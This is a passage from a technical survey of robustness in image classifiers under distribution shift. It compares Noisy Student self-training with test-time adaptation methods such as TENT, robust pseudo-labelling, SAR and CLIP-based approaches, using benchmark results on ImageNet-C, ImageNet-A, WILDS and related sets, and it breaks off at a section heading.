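The overlap between RandAugment and the benchmarks' image changes cannot be the main explanation for EfficientNet-L2's gain, because the version without self-training also used RandAugment. There are also too few exact matches to explain the gain. Brightness and contrast are two of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. If their corruption errors were close to the average of 47.5, removing every error on both would lower the mCE by only 2/15 × 47.5, or 6.3. Brightness, translation and rotation are three of the ten perturbations in ImageNet-P, and removing every flip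 on them would lower the mFR by about 8.2. Both figures are well short of the actual reductions. ImageNet-A contains no artificial changes, so it has no such matches.

Self-training uses the same edits differently, because the student is trained to match the teacher's prediction for the undistorted photograph. This directly rewards stable predictions on millions of additional photographs. It may explain why the flip rate fell so much, but that would still be an effect of self-training. Scores for each corruption would show whether the gain is concentrated on those that resemble RandAugment's edits, but the published tables give only averages.

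### More varied images and the missing comparisons

JFT contains many more scenes, viewpoints and image qualities than ImageNet, so training on its photographs might help a network regardless of how they were labelled. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-101 trained on JFT with JFT's own labels. It was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-101 on both clean images (79.2% against 77.4%) and corrupted images (53.5% against 46.1%). But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.23, so training on JFT's images did not raise it above the trend.

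Five networks that the Big Transfer project trained on a large part of the full ImageNet collection were also 0.3 to 1.4 points below the trend, so more labelled pictures are evidently not enough to lift a network above it. But these networks differ too much from EfficientNet-L2 for a comparison to show what self-training adds.

A closer comparison is with the networks that Yalniz and colleagues self-trained on YFCC100M photographs, without Noisy Student's strong noise. The scores in the table come from Taori and colleagues.

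| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Self-training | 79.2 | 50.2 | +0.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Ordinary | 77.6 | 45.6 | +0.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Self-training | 80.3 | 52.6 | +0.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, smaller | Ordinary | 78.2 | 51.0 | −0.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, smaller | Self-training | 80.9 | 55.7 | +0.5 |
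| ResNeXt-101, larger | Ordinary | 79.3 | 49.7 | −0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, larger | Self-training | 81.6 | 58.0 | +0.7 |

All four networks improved on both measures. The gain in effective robustness is small, between 0.3 and 1.3 points, but chance is a less likely explanation because all four networks show it. Most of the gain on corrupted images is what higher clean accuracy would bring. DPN-98, a standard network without self-training, has the same 79.2% clean accuracy as the self-trained ResNet-50 and scores 51.8% on corrupted images.

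Versions of the same four networks had an effective robustness of 1.2 to 1.4 points when they learned from hashtagged pictures with a teacher that had also learned from hashtags. Networks trained directly on Instagram hashtags had similar values. The images and the teacher's training therefore seem to matter at least as much as the use of pseudo-labels. None of these pairs is a controlled comparison, because other research groups trained the ordinary networks with their own settings.

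Several comparisons missing from Xie and colleagues' paper would help separate the explanations:

| Missing comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 trained on JFT's own labels | Whether pseudo-labels add anything to the extra images |
| A student without noise, scored on all three tests | Whether noise improves robustness as well as clean accuracy |
| EfficientNet-B0 to B7 with and without self-training, scored on all three tests | Whether the gain depends on a very large network |
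| Ordinary training with as many image views as the student had | Whether longer training explains part of the gain |

The training lengths differ considerably. Over 350 passes through ImageNet, a network trains on about 450 million labelled images, counting repeats. The final student trained on about 13 billion images in total, because it was given 28 pseudo-labelled images for each labelled one. Big Transfer's largest network comes close to the first missing comparison, since it was trained on JFT's labels and reached 87.5% clean accuracy. However, it has 928 million parameters, and Xie and colleagues list no robustness scores for it.

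### Self-training on other kinds of shift

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled test on different data in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. WILDS is a collection of datasets in which the test data come from different places, times or groups of people than the training data. The researchers added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets.

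For each dataset, all methods used the same labelled examples, and all methods that used unlabelled examples used the same ones. Where possible, the unlabelled examples came from the same places or groups as the test examples, but did not include the test examples. The unlabelled wildlife photographs came from additional cameras, and the unlabelled online comments came from additional articles. The researchers tuned each method separately on labelled data from a third set of places. In image classification, ordinary training used the same strong augmentation as self-training.

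They compared three forms of self-training. Pseudo-Label has no separate teacher; the network assigns new labels to each batch as it learns. FixMatch does the same, but it labels a lightly altered copy of each image and trains on a heavily altered one. Noisy Student fully trains a teacher before the teacher assigns any labels, then alternates between labelling and training a student.

The table gives scores on the shifted test data, with the standard deviation between runs. The scales differ between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row. Higher scores are better in every row.

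| Dataset and score | Ordinary training | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital, accuracy (%) | 82.0 ± 7.4 | 67.7 ± 8.2 | 71.0 ± 4.9 | 86.7 ± 1.7 |
| Land use in later satellite images, accuracy in the worst region (%) | 34.8 ± 1.5 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 32.1 ± 2.0 | 37.8 ± 0.6 |
| Animals at new camera sites, F1 score averaged over species | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 30.3 ± 0.4 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 32.1 ± 0.7 |
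| Wealth in new countries, correlation | 0.49 ± 0.06 | – | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.42 ± 0.11 |
| Wheat heads in new fields, accuracy (%) | 50.5 ± 1.7 | 42.7 ± 4.8 | – | 49.3 ± 3.7 |
| Activity of new types of molecule, average precision | 28.3 ± 0.1 | 19.7 ± 0.1 | – | 27.5 ± 0.1 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy in the worst group (%) | 66.6 ± 1.6 | 66.9 ± 2.6 | – | – |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer (%) | 54.2 ± 0.8 | 52.3 ± 1.1 | – | – |

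Noisy Student beat ordinary training on two of the six datasets where the researchers tried it. The gain on satellite images is small but fairly secure, because it is more than three times its standard error even if each method had only three runs. The gain on tissue images is less certain, because with at most ten runs the average for ordinary training has a standard error of at least 2.3 points, about half the gain. Noisy Student's results on tissue images also varied less between runs, which is a clearer benefit than the higher average.

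Augmentation raised the score on the tissue images more than self-training did. Ordinary training without augmentation scored 70.8%. Augmentation added 11.2 points, and Noisy Student added a further 4.7. If Noisy Student had been compared with a network trained without augmentation, self-training would have appeared to add almost 16 points. The augmentation includes colour changes that resemble differences in how hospitals stain their tissue, much as some augmentations resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

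Pseudo-Label was slightly more accurate than ordinary training on tissue from the training hospitals (91.3% against 90.6%) but 14.3 points less accurate at the new hospital, so a test on familiar data alone would have missed the drop. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that continuously changing the pseudo-labels from the start of training may be harmful. Xie and colleagues similarly used a fully trained teacher because a network early in training is too inaccurate to supply useful labels.

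The camera-trap result is perhaps the closest to the JFT experiment, because the unlabelled photographs did not come from the test locations. Self-training brought no gain in the camera-trap experiment. However, there were only about 819,000 unlabelled photographs, four times the number of labelled ones, while Xie and colleagues had about a hundred times as many unlabelled images as labelled ones.

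The failures on wheat and molecules are also weaker evidence about the full method than they seem, because the researchers used no augmentation on those tasks, which deprived Noisy Student of an important source of noise. Predicting wealth differs in another way, since the answer is a number rather than a class.

For the satellite images, the researchers also had the true labels of the "unlabelled" set. Ordinary training with those labels reached 58.7% in the worst region. Noisy Student's 3-point gain was therefore only about an eighth of the gain from labelling the same images.

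Sagawa and colleagues found that FixMatch did well on a standard shift from photographs to sketches but lowered the average score on all four WILDS datasets where they tried it. Success on one shift is weak evidence of success on another, so results on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are limited evidence of how well Noisy Student would work elsewhere.

### When pseudo-labels correct errors

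The expansion theory of Wei and colleagues also sets a limit on the student's error. Let c again be the factor by which a small group of images grows when its neighbours are added, and μ the share of images that a small permitted change could turn into another class. For a student that fits the pseudo-labels while giving neighbouring images the same answer,

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

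If c is 6 and μ is negligible, a teacher with 10% error produces a student with at most 4% error. If μ is 1%, the limit rises to 6.4%. The guarantee requires c to be greater than 3, and the guaranteed improvement disappears as c approaches 3.

The teacher must also mislabel less than a third of every class. In the formula, c can be at most 1 divided by the teacher's error rate on its worst class. If a teacher mislabels a quarter of all lynxes, for example, c is at most 4, and the largest reduction in overall errors that the formula can guarantee is a third, however well the teacher labels the other classes.

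Stronger augmentation gives each image more neighbours, which can increase c. This fits the WILDS results, where Noisy Student helped only on image classification tasks with strong augmentation. But self-training can work even when the conditions don't hold. In the worst region of the satellite data, Noisy Student helped even though the ordinary network misclassified about 65% of the images.

### Large shifts and gradual ones

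A teacher's labels may not be useful if the new data differ too much from the data it was trained on. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) construct a case in which a classifier is perfect on the original data but gives every example the wrong pseudo-label after the shift, so self-training on those labels changes nothing.

Their remedy is to use unlabelled data from intermediate stages. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes the procedure as

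hₜ = the classifier f that minimises Σ ℓ( f(x), hₜ₋₁(x) ) over the images x from stage t.

Here h₀ is the classifier trained on labelled data, and each later classifier learns from the pseudo-labels produced by the previous one. If each stage differs only slightly from the last, most pseudo-labels are correct.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees and on American high-school portraits, which a network had to classify by gender. The labelled portraits date from 1905 to 1935 and the test portraits from 1969 to 1973. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

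| Training | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final stage only | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all stages mixed together | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Self-training stage by stage | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The order of the images matters much more for the digits than for the portraits. The images themselves must also change a little at each stage. When Kumar and colleagues instead mixed in a growing share of fully rotated digits, accuracy was only 33.5%.

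Errors can still build up from stage to stage. With unlimited data, the theory limits the loss after T stages to βᵀ⁺¹ times the initial loss, where β is at least 2. Even with the smallest possible β, an initial loss of 1% could grow to 64% after five stages. Kumar and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially, though their experimental results were much better than this limit.

Soft pseudo-labels worked less well than hard ones in these experiments, with 80.1% on the portraits compared with 82.6% in the same series of runs. Noisy Student can use soft labels because its noise keeps the student from copying the teacher. But it does not use stages, since all three rounds drew on the same mixed pool of photographs.

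### Misleading backgrounds

Self-training can also reduce a network's reliance on a misleading feature, such as the green pasture behind a cow. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, study a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is unrelated to it in the unlabelled data. Their classifier gives each image a score, and the sign of the score decides the class. Self-training then lowers the average of

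exp( −|score| ),

which is small when the classifier is confident, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a classifier separates cows from camels, adding 1 to the score for grass and subtracting 1 for sand. In the unlabelled photographs, each animal appears equally often on grass and on sand. A clearly visible cow contributes 3, so its score is 4 on grass and 2 on sand, and the average loss is (0.018 + 0.135)/2 = 0.077. If the classifier ignored the background, the score would always be 3 and the loss would be 0.050. Self-training on such photographs therefore pushes the classifier to ignore the background.

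Now suppose the animal is so hard to see that it contributes 0. The loss is 0.368 with the background and 1 without it. Self-training on these photographs makes the classifier rely more on the background, since that is the only way to become confident. In this example, ignoring the background lowers the average loss only if fewer than about 4% of the photographs are this unclear.

Chen and colleagues prove that self-training removes the misleading feature if the classes are well separated and the starting classifier is already fairly accurate and does not rely too much on the feature. Their experiments with neural networks support this. In one, hair colour perfectly matched gender in the labelled photographs of celebrities but not in the unlabelled ones, and self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. In another, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its class 95% of the time, and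 self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When the colour matched 97% of the time, the starting classifier was only 72% accurate, and self-training lowered its accuracy to 67%.

They suggest that varied unlabelled images may have helped Noisy Student in the same way. Xie and colleagues show an ImageNet-A photograph that fits this idea. EfficientNet-L2 without self-training labelled a dragonfly "bullfrog", possibly because of a dark lotus leaf on the water, and the self-trained network labelled it correctly. But Xie and colleagues selected the photograph as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

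Choosing the JFT photographs by a small network's confidence may also have kept some misleading backgrounds, since a network that relies on grass to recognise cows is likely to be most confident about cows in pastures. To measure the effect of this choice, researchers could train one student on the most confident photographs and another on a random sample from the same pool, then test both on ImageNet-A.

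## Self-training on the test images themselves

Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier on the unlabelled images it has to classify, so it does not need the large pool of extra images or the new training run that Noisy Student Training needs. For example, it suits a hospital that has bought a new scanner but has no labelled scans from it and no access to the classifier's original training images.

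*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Test-time training first teaches the network a second task that needs no human labels, such as recognising how far a picture has been rotated. Training on that task can then continue with the test images. Fully test-time adaptation needs no such preparation, so testers can apply it to networks that others have trained and published.

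### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

The simplest form of fully test-time adaptation leaves every learned parameter unchanged. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, applied it to networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNet-50. Each filter in these networks produces a grid of values for every image, and batch normalisation rescales each value z:

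output = γ × (z − μ) / σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's values over many images and positions. The scale γ and the shift β are learned parameters. During testing, a network normally keeps the μ and σ of its training images, but these can be wrong for corrupted images. Suppose a filter's values have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, but mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 in fog. A value of 2 is then unusually high for a foggy image, but normalizing it with the clean-image statistics gives 0, the average.

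Schneider and colleagues mixed the old statistics with new ones from n test images:

μ = N/(N + n) × μ of the training images + n/(N + n) × μ of the test images.

They mixed the variances, σ², in the same way. N sets how many images the training statistics count for. If N is 16 and n is 8, the training statistics have a weight of two thirds.

The researchers divided the 50,000 images for each corruption and severity into batches and calculated new statistics for each batch. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 71.4 with one image per batch, to 65.0 with eight, and to 62.2 with all 50,000. Even one image helps, because each filter produces values at many positions in it. Gains beyond 32 to 64 images were small. In a separate test of 25 public networks, the method usually lowered the mCE by about 10 points.

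The filters did not change, so these gains show that the corrupted images still contain much of the information a network needs. However, ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%, and it did not improve on ImageNetV2. A large ResNeXt-101 trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures got slightly worse on ImageNet-C, with its mCE rising from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so many pictures had already removed the mismatch in the statistics.

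### Entropy minimisation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also update the scale γ and the shift β. Without labels they cannot compute the usual loss, so they minimise the entropy of the predictions instead:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₀₀₀ ln p₁₀₀₀).

Entropy is low when a classifier is confident. With three classes, it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 1.10 for three equal probabilities. The probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 have an entropy of about 0.52. Wang and colleagues chose entropy as the loss because predictions with low entropy were more often correct on corrupted images, and stronger corruption raised the entropy.

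Their method, TENT, does the following for each batch:

1. Calculate μ and σ from the batch, ignoring the training statistics.
2. Predict the labels.
3. Work out how small changes to γ and β would affect the average entropy.
4. Change γ and β slightly to lower it, leaving all other parameters as they are.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. TENT predicts each batch's labels before it updates the network, so a batch benefits only from the updates made on earlier batches.

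With batches of 64 images, TENT lowered ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% when Wang and colleagues updated only the normalization statistics. The error was 42.3% when they updated the network on all the images before making any predictions. These figures are raw error rates rather than mCEs.

TENT cannot learn from one image at a time, because the easiest way to lower the entropy of a single prediction is to raise the probability of the top-ranked class. It also did not help on ImageNetV2. For a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

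### Pseudo-labels and a loss that tolerates mistakes

Entropy minimisation is a form of self-training in which the network is its own teacher. With soft pseudo-labels, the loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. If the teacher is always identical to the student, this loss equals the entropy of the student's predictions.

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, compared entropy minimisation with soft and hard pseudo-labels. For a hard pseudo-label, the loss is −ln p, where p is the student's probability for the teacher's top class. This loss is largest when the student considers the pseudo-label unlikely, so wrong labels can have a strong influence. Rusak and colleagues therefore introduced robust pseudo-labelling, which replaces −ln p with the generalised cross-entropy:

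loss = (1 − p^q) / q, where q is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1.

The derivative of this loss with respect to p is −p^(q−1), which equals p^q × (−1/p). Since −1/p is the derivative of −ln p,

gradient of the robust loss = p^q × gradient of the ordinary loss.

Each image's gradient is therefore weighted by p^q. With q = 0.8, the weight is about 0.92 for p = 0.9 and about 0.16 for p = 0.1. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient for the pseudo-label's logit has a size of 1 − p, so it is nine times as large for an image with p = 0.1 as for one with p = 0.9 (0.9 against 0.1). Under the robust loss, it is only about one and a half times as large (0.14 against 0.09).

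As q approaches 0, the robust loss becomes the ordinary one. At q = 1, the weight is p itself.

Rusak and colleagues tested the losses on the four held-out corruptions, where an unadapted ResNet-50 had an mCE of 69.5. Soft pseudo-labels lowered it to 60.1. Hard pseudo-labels lowered it to 51.9 at best, when the researchers discarded labels with a confidence below 0.5. The robust loss lowered it to 49.7 with no labels discarded.

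Soft labels probably did worst because the student starts as a copy of its teacher and, without the noise used in Noisy Student Training, already gives almost the same probabilities. The robust loss also did better when the teacher changed after every step (49.2) than when it never changed (54.0).

### Results on ImageNet-C

A tester without labels cannot tell which learning rate works best on the test images. Rusak and colleagues therefore chose the learning rate and the number of passes on the held-out corruptions, then used the same settings on the 15 test corruptions and on other datasets. This is fair, although the held-out corruptions resemble some of the test corruptions.

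The table shows mCE for six networks. In the "statistics only" column, each network uses new values of μ and σ but keeps its γ and β.

| Network | Unadapted | Statistics only | Entropy minimisation | Robust pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment with AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 34.8 |
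| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 28.3 | – | 23.0 | 22.0 |

More than half of ResNet-50's gain comes from the new statistics alone. The Instagram network gains nothing from new statistics but almost 11 points from pseudo-labels, so the two steps correct partly different problems. EfficientNet-L2 also improves, even though it had already learned from pseudo-labels on millions of photographs. Its mCE of 22.0 corresponds to a plain error of 17.1%.

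Some of the apparent differences between methods come from careful tuning. TENT, which minimises entropy, gives ResNet-50 an mCE of 53.5 with its published settings. The settings that Rusak and colleagues chose for entropy minimisation lower this to 51.6. That gain of 1.9 points is larger than the 1.1-point gap between entropy minimisation and robust pseudo-labels. Researchers who tune only their own method can therefore easily find an advantage that comes from the tuning alone.

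The best choice of parameters to update depends on the network. On the held-out corruptions, ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 48.9 when Rusak and colleagues updated only γ and β, and 51.5 when they updated all parameters. In a separate experiment, they used a different loss to adapt a vision transformer. Its mCE on the test corruptions fell from 62.3 to 51.8 with a limited update, and to 43.5 when they updated all parameters.

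Adaptation also has drawbacks. It made ResNet-50 overconfident, raising the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points. At severity 5, the gap was 18.7 points. Adapted networks also became less accurate on clean images. Using statistics from clean images, Rusak and colleagues measured 74.2% accuracy before adaptation. After adaptation to corruptions at severity 5, accuracy was 69.8% with robust pseudo-labels and 68.0% with entropy minimisation. A system should therefore restore its original parameters when conditions return to normal.

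### ImageNet-A and other difficult shifts

Robust pseudo-labels lowered the ImageNet-A error of EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student Training from 16.5% to 14.8%, or about 130 fewer errors on the 7,500 photographs. The network had already classified more than four fifths of the photographs correctly, so most of its pseudo-labels were right.

ResNet-50 gained nothing from self-training on ImageNet-A, because the dataset contains only photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified. The dataset's own labels are mostly correct, but the pseudo-labels are ResNet-50's wrong predictions, so every one reinforces a mistake. The expansion theory also requires neighbouring images with correct pseudo-labels to correct the errors, and here there are none.

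Rusak and colleagues write that adaptation increased ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-A from 0% to 0.13%, but these figures are its accuracy, so the error fell from 100% to 99.87%. They give the chance level as 0.1%, which is the accuracy of guessing among all 1,000 classes instead of the 200 used in standard ImageNet-A scoring. An accuracy of 0.13% is about ten correct answers, which is not evidence that the model learned anything.

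The researchers also tested adaptation on ImageNet-D, a set of pictures in six styles that they put together from an existing collection. The table shows top-1 error in per cent before and after adaptation for four of the styles.

| Style | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | EfficientNet-L2, before | EfficientNet-L2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 76.0 | 63.6 | 45.0 | 37.9 |
| Sketches | 82.0 | 73.0 | 56.4 | 51.5 |
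| Infographics | 89.6 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 94.3 |
| Quick drawings | 99.2 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |

Rusak and colleagues suggest that adaptation fails when the initial error is very high, because the pseudo-labels are then poor. This fits the results on quick drawings but does not fully explain those on infographics, where ResNet-50 started with a higher error than EfficientNet-L2 and still improved, while EfficientNet-L2 got much worse. Low starting accuracy is a warning sign, but it does not reliably predict whether adaptation will work.

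### Why adapted scores need their own ranking

Unadapted mCE measures how well a classifier handles each corrupted image on its own, while adapted mCE measures its performance when it can also learn from many other images with the same corruption. The tester makes adaptation easier by keeping each corruption and severity separate and by restarting from the original network when the corruption changes. A classifier in a car doesn't have this help when the car drives out of a tunnel into rain.

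The two scores can rank networks in opposite orders. Group normalisation, an alternative to batch normalisation, calculates its statistics within each image. Schneider and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4, better than the ordinary version's 76.7. But new statistics lowered the ordinary version's mCE to 62.2, which made it the better network. The comparison without new statistics matters when the images are unrelated, and the comparison with them matters when many images share a corruption, as when a camera produces the same kind of blur all day.

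A ranking that mixes adapted and unadapted scores would also be unfair to unadapted networks. In the ImageNet-C table above, the adapted ResNet-50 (50.5) would rank above the unadapted ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix (53.6), although the second network reaches 41.7 with the same adaptation. The ImageNet-C protocol also excludes training on ImageNet-C images, and adaptation uses these images, though without their labels. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting one score without adaptation, one with batches of eight images and one with all 50,000.

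Scores from adapted networks are comparable only if the test conditions match. These conditions include whether the network predicts each batch as it arrives or only after processing all the images, how large the batches are, and when the tester resets the network. *Tempora* (2026), which studies how useful adaptation is under time limits, uses batches of 64 and only severity 5, so its results cannot be compared with averages over all five severities.

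### Small batches, mixed corruptions and sorted classes

Most published gains come from large batches in which all images have the same corruption and the classes are well mixed. Schneider and colleagues found that when they ignored the training statistics, ResNet-50 needed about eight images per batch to match its unadapted score. Mixing in the training statistics solves this problem for μ and σ, but it does not give TENT a useful loss for a single image.

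When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruption types and severities, re-estimating the batch normalization statistics on the test images lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because statistics averaged over fog, noise and blur do not describe any of them well.

Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which avoids this problem by calculating statistics separately for each image. But the same learned parameters still have to work for every corruption at once. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adapted a vision transformer to each of the 15 corruptions separately and compared the directions in which its parameters moved. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 means identical directions, and the direction for one corruption had almost nothing in common with those for some of the others. One strong earlier method was 71.3% accurate on separate corruptions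 but only 65.9% accurate on mixed ones.

The next table shows results for a vision transformer on mixed corruptions at severity 5. EATA is a version of TENT that skips unreliable images and limits how much the parameters can change. SAR also skips unreliable images, and it searches for parameters that keep the entropy low even when the parameters change slightly. Running time is relative to the unadapted network, and Fan and colleagues measured it on a broader mixture of images.

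| Method | Accuracy (%) | Running time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.5 | 100 |
| TENT | 63.2 | 226 |
| EATA | 64.3 | 239 |
| SAR | 60.8 | 440 |
| MoETTA | 67.2 | 247 |

Adaptation can therefore help with mixed corruptions, at least for this network. MoETTA, the method Fan and colleagues propose, keeps several sets of normalisation parameters and chooses one for each image. It depends on a term in the loss that spreads the images across these sets. Without that term, accuracy dropped to 26.3%, less than half that of the unadapted network.

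Fan and colleagues also added ImageNet-A, sketches and artistic renditions to the mixture. On this larger mixture, MoETTA scored 65.1% and the unadapted network scored 54.2%. If the mixture includes all the corrupted images at severity 5, ImageNet-A makes up less than 1% of it, so accuracy on ImageNet-A has almost no effect on the average.

The order of the classes can also cause errors. If a camera films only dogs for an hour, batch normalisation subtracts the features common to all dogs as part of the average, although they help to tell dogs from cats. TENT's training signal is also misleading, since predicting "dog" more often lowers the entropy without causing any immediate errors.

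In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted images by class to varying degrees. Most of the methods they tested on CLIP stayed close to the unadapted accuracy rather than collapsing, but got worse as the sorting increased. Two methods designed for such sequences did better when the classes arrived one after another, with accuracies of 53.5% and 71.0%. These methods estimate which classes are currently common, so their scores partly reflect information in the order of the images, which a shuffled test would not contain.

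### Collapse over long streams

TENT's loss is the entropy of the network's predictions, so a classifier that always predicts "goldfish" with complete certainty achieves the lowest possible loss, zero. A network usually starts far from this solution and improves at first, but small errors can accumulate because each update affects the predictions used for the next one.

Rusak and colleagues found that both entropy minimisation and robust pseudo-labelling eventually collapsed when run for too many passes through the images. They avoided this by using the held-out corruptions to choose when to stop, but a classifier that has to keep adapting to a camera's images for months has no such stopping point.

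Huang and colleagues observed a similar collapse with CLIP. They let updates accumulate across images in TPT, a method that normally starts afresh for each one. Accuracy was good over the first 500 images, fell below 10% within four blocks of 500, and ended at about 3%. The decline was slower when they reset the model more often.

SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), combines three safeguards. It ignores images whose predictions have high entropy, since these tend to produce large and unreliable updates. For the remaining images, it minimises the highest entropy found near the current parameters θ:

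minimum over θ of the maximum over ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of H( prediction with parameters θ + ε ).

Here ε is a small change to the parameters and ρ is its largest permitted size. A network that meets this goal stays confident after a slightly wrong update. Finally, SAR tracks a moving average of the entropy and restores the original parameters if this average becomes very low. The method aims for low entropy, but extremely low entropy on difficult images suggests that the network has collapsed.

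SAR does not always beat simpler methods. With CLIP on ImageNet-C, Huang and colleagues measured 31.6% accuracy for SAR and 26.9% for TENT, but on the mixed corruptions that Fan and colleagues used, SAR did worse than TENT and took almost twice as long. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes a successor to SAR that adds penalties intended to stop the network's internal features from collapsing.

*RDumb* (2023) proposes a simpler remedy, restoring the original parameters at regular intervals. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every situation. It also reports that performance declines over long streams of artistic renditions and other natural shifts, while the *RDumb* experiments covered only corruptions. Both objections are reasonable, but a temporary return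 to the original accuracy is a much smaller problem than a permanent collapse.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared ten methods in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). According to *BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark for adaptation on small devices, they found that the methods are sensitive to their settings, depend heavily on the network they start from, and work for only some kinds of shift. Later results support this. For instance, Huang and colleagues found a 5.3-point difference between the best and worst learning rates for TPT. *BoTTA* also cites evidence that re-estimating the normalisation statistics can beat more complex methods when predictions have to keep up with incoming images.

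### Adapting CLIP

Much of the recent research adapts CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of the class names. Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 methods with the same code, using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The table gives the accuracy of some of these methods in per cent.

| Method | What it changes | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.9 | 25.5 |
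| TPT | Learned additions to the text description of each class | 52.1 | 25.6 |
| TPS | The representation of each class | 58.4 | 27.4 |
| ZERO | Nothing; confident predictions on altered copies of the image vote | 56.1 | 23.0 |
| OnZeta | An estimate of how common each class is | 48.6 | 29.4 |
| BATCLIP | Normalisation layers for images and text | 48.6 | 30.9 |

TPS gains more than 10 points on ImageNet-A but only 2 on ImageNet-C, while BATCLIP gains more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-A. DeYO had the best result on ImageNet-C, at 35.0%. Like TENT, it updates normalisation layers, but it selects its images more carefully. No method was best on both kinds of shift. Huang and colleagues explain that corruptions directly disturb low-level image statistics, which normalisation layers can readjust. They cite earlier evidence that this readjustment helps less with more abstract shifts.

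The gains on ImageNet-A need not come from learning. ZERO gains 8 points without changing any parameters, by classifying many altered copies of each photograph and keeping only the confident predictions. TPT and TPS also use altered copies. For TPS, using more copies added 7.5 points and discarding those with uncertain predictions added about 7.8, while repeating the update added less than 0.8. Many of the copies are crops, and Taesiri and colleagues had already raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A by keeping its most confident prediction from enlarged crops of each image. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finding the object in the photograph.

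Average accuracy can also hide severe failures. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that TENT raised CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 24.5% to 25.2%. Accuracy rose from 17.3% to 22.5% on images with changed contrast, but fell from 11.1% to 5.2% on images with Gaussian noise. CLIP misclassified almost nine out of ten of these noisy images before adaptation, so TENT mostly made it more confident in wrong answers.

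Zeng and colleagues therefore try to improve the predictions before using them for self-training. They bring the image representations closer to those of the class names and remove the parts that no combination of class names can express, such as some background detail. Self-training on the resulting predictions raised average accuracy to 32.2% and accuracy on Gaussian noise to 21.2%.

Modi, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models*, treat each image separately, which avoids large batches and accumulated errors. For every image, they train a small new network to reproduce CLIP's internal features, use it to classify that image, and then discard what it has learned. They report a 9.8% improvement in accuracy over unadapted CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet. Because nothing carries over to the next image, the method cannot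 collapse over a long stream, but it also cannot learn from repeated examples of the same corruption.

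## Self-training compared with other ways of learning from large image collections

Noisy Student Training is one of several ways to learn from more images than people could label by hand. The Instagram-trained ResNeXt learned from hashtags, CLIP and its successors from captions, and the DINO networks from images alone. By 2025 the best of these networks had passed Noisy Student's scores on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. But most of them are larger and were trained on far more images, so their lead is weak evidence that their training methods are better.

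### What each network learns to predict

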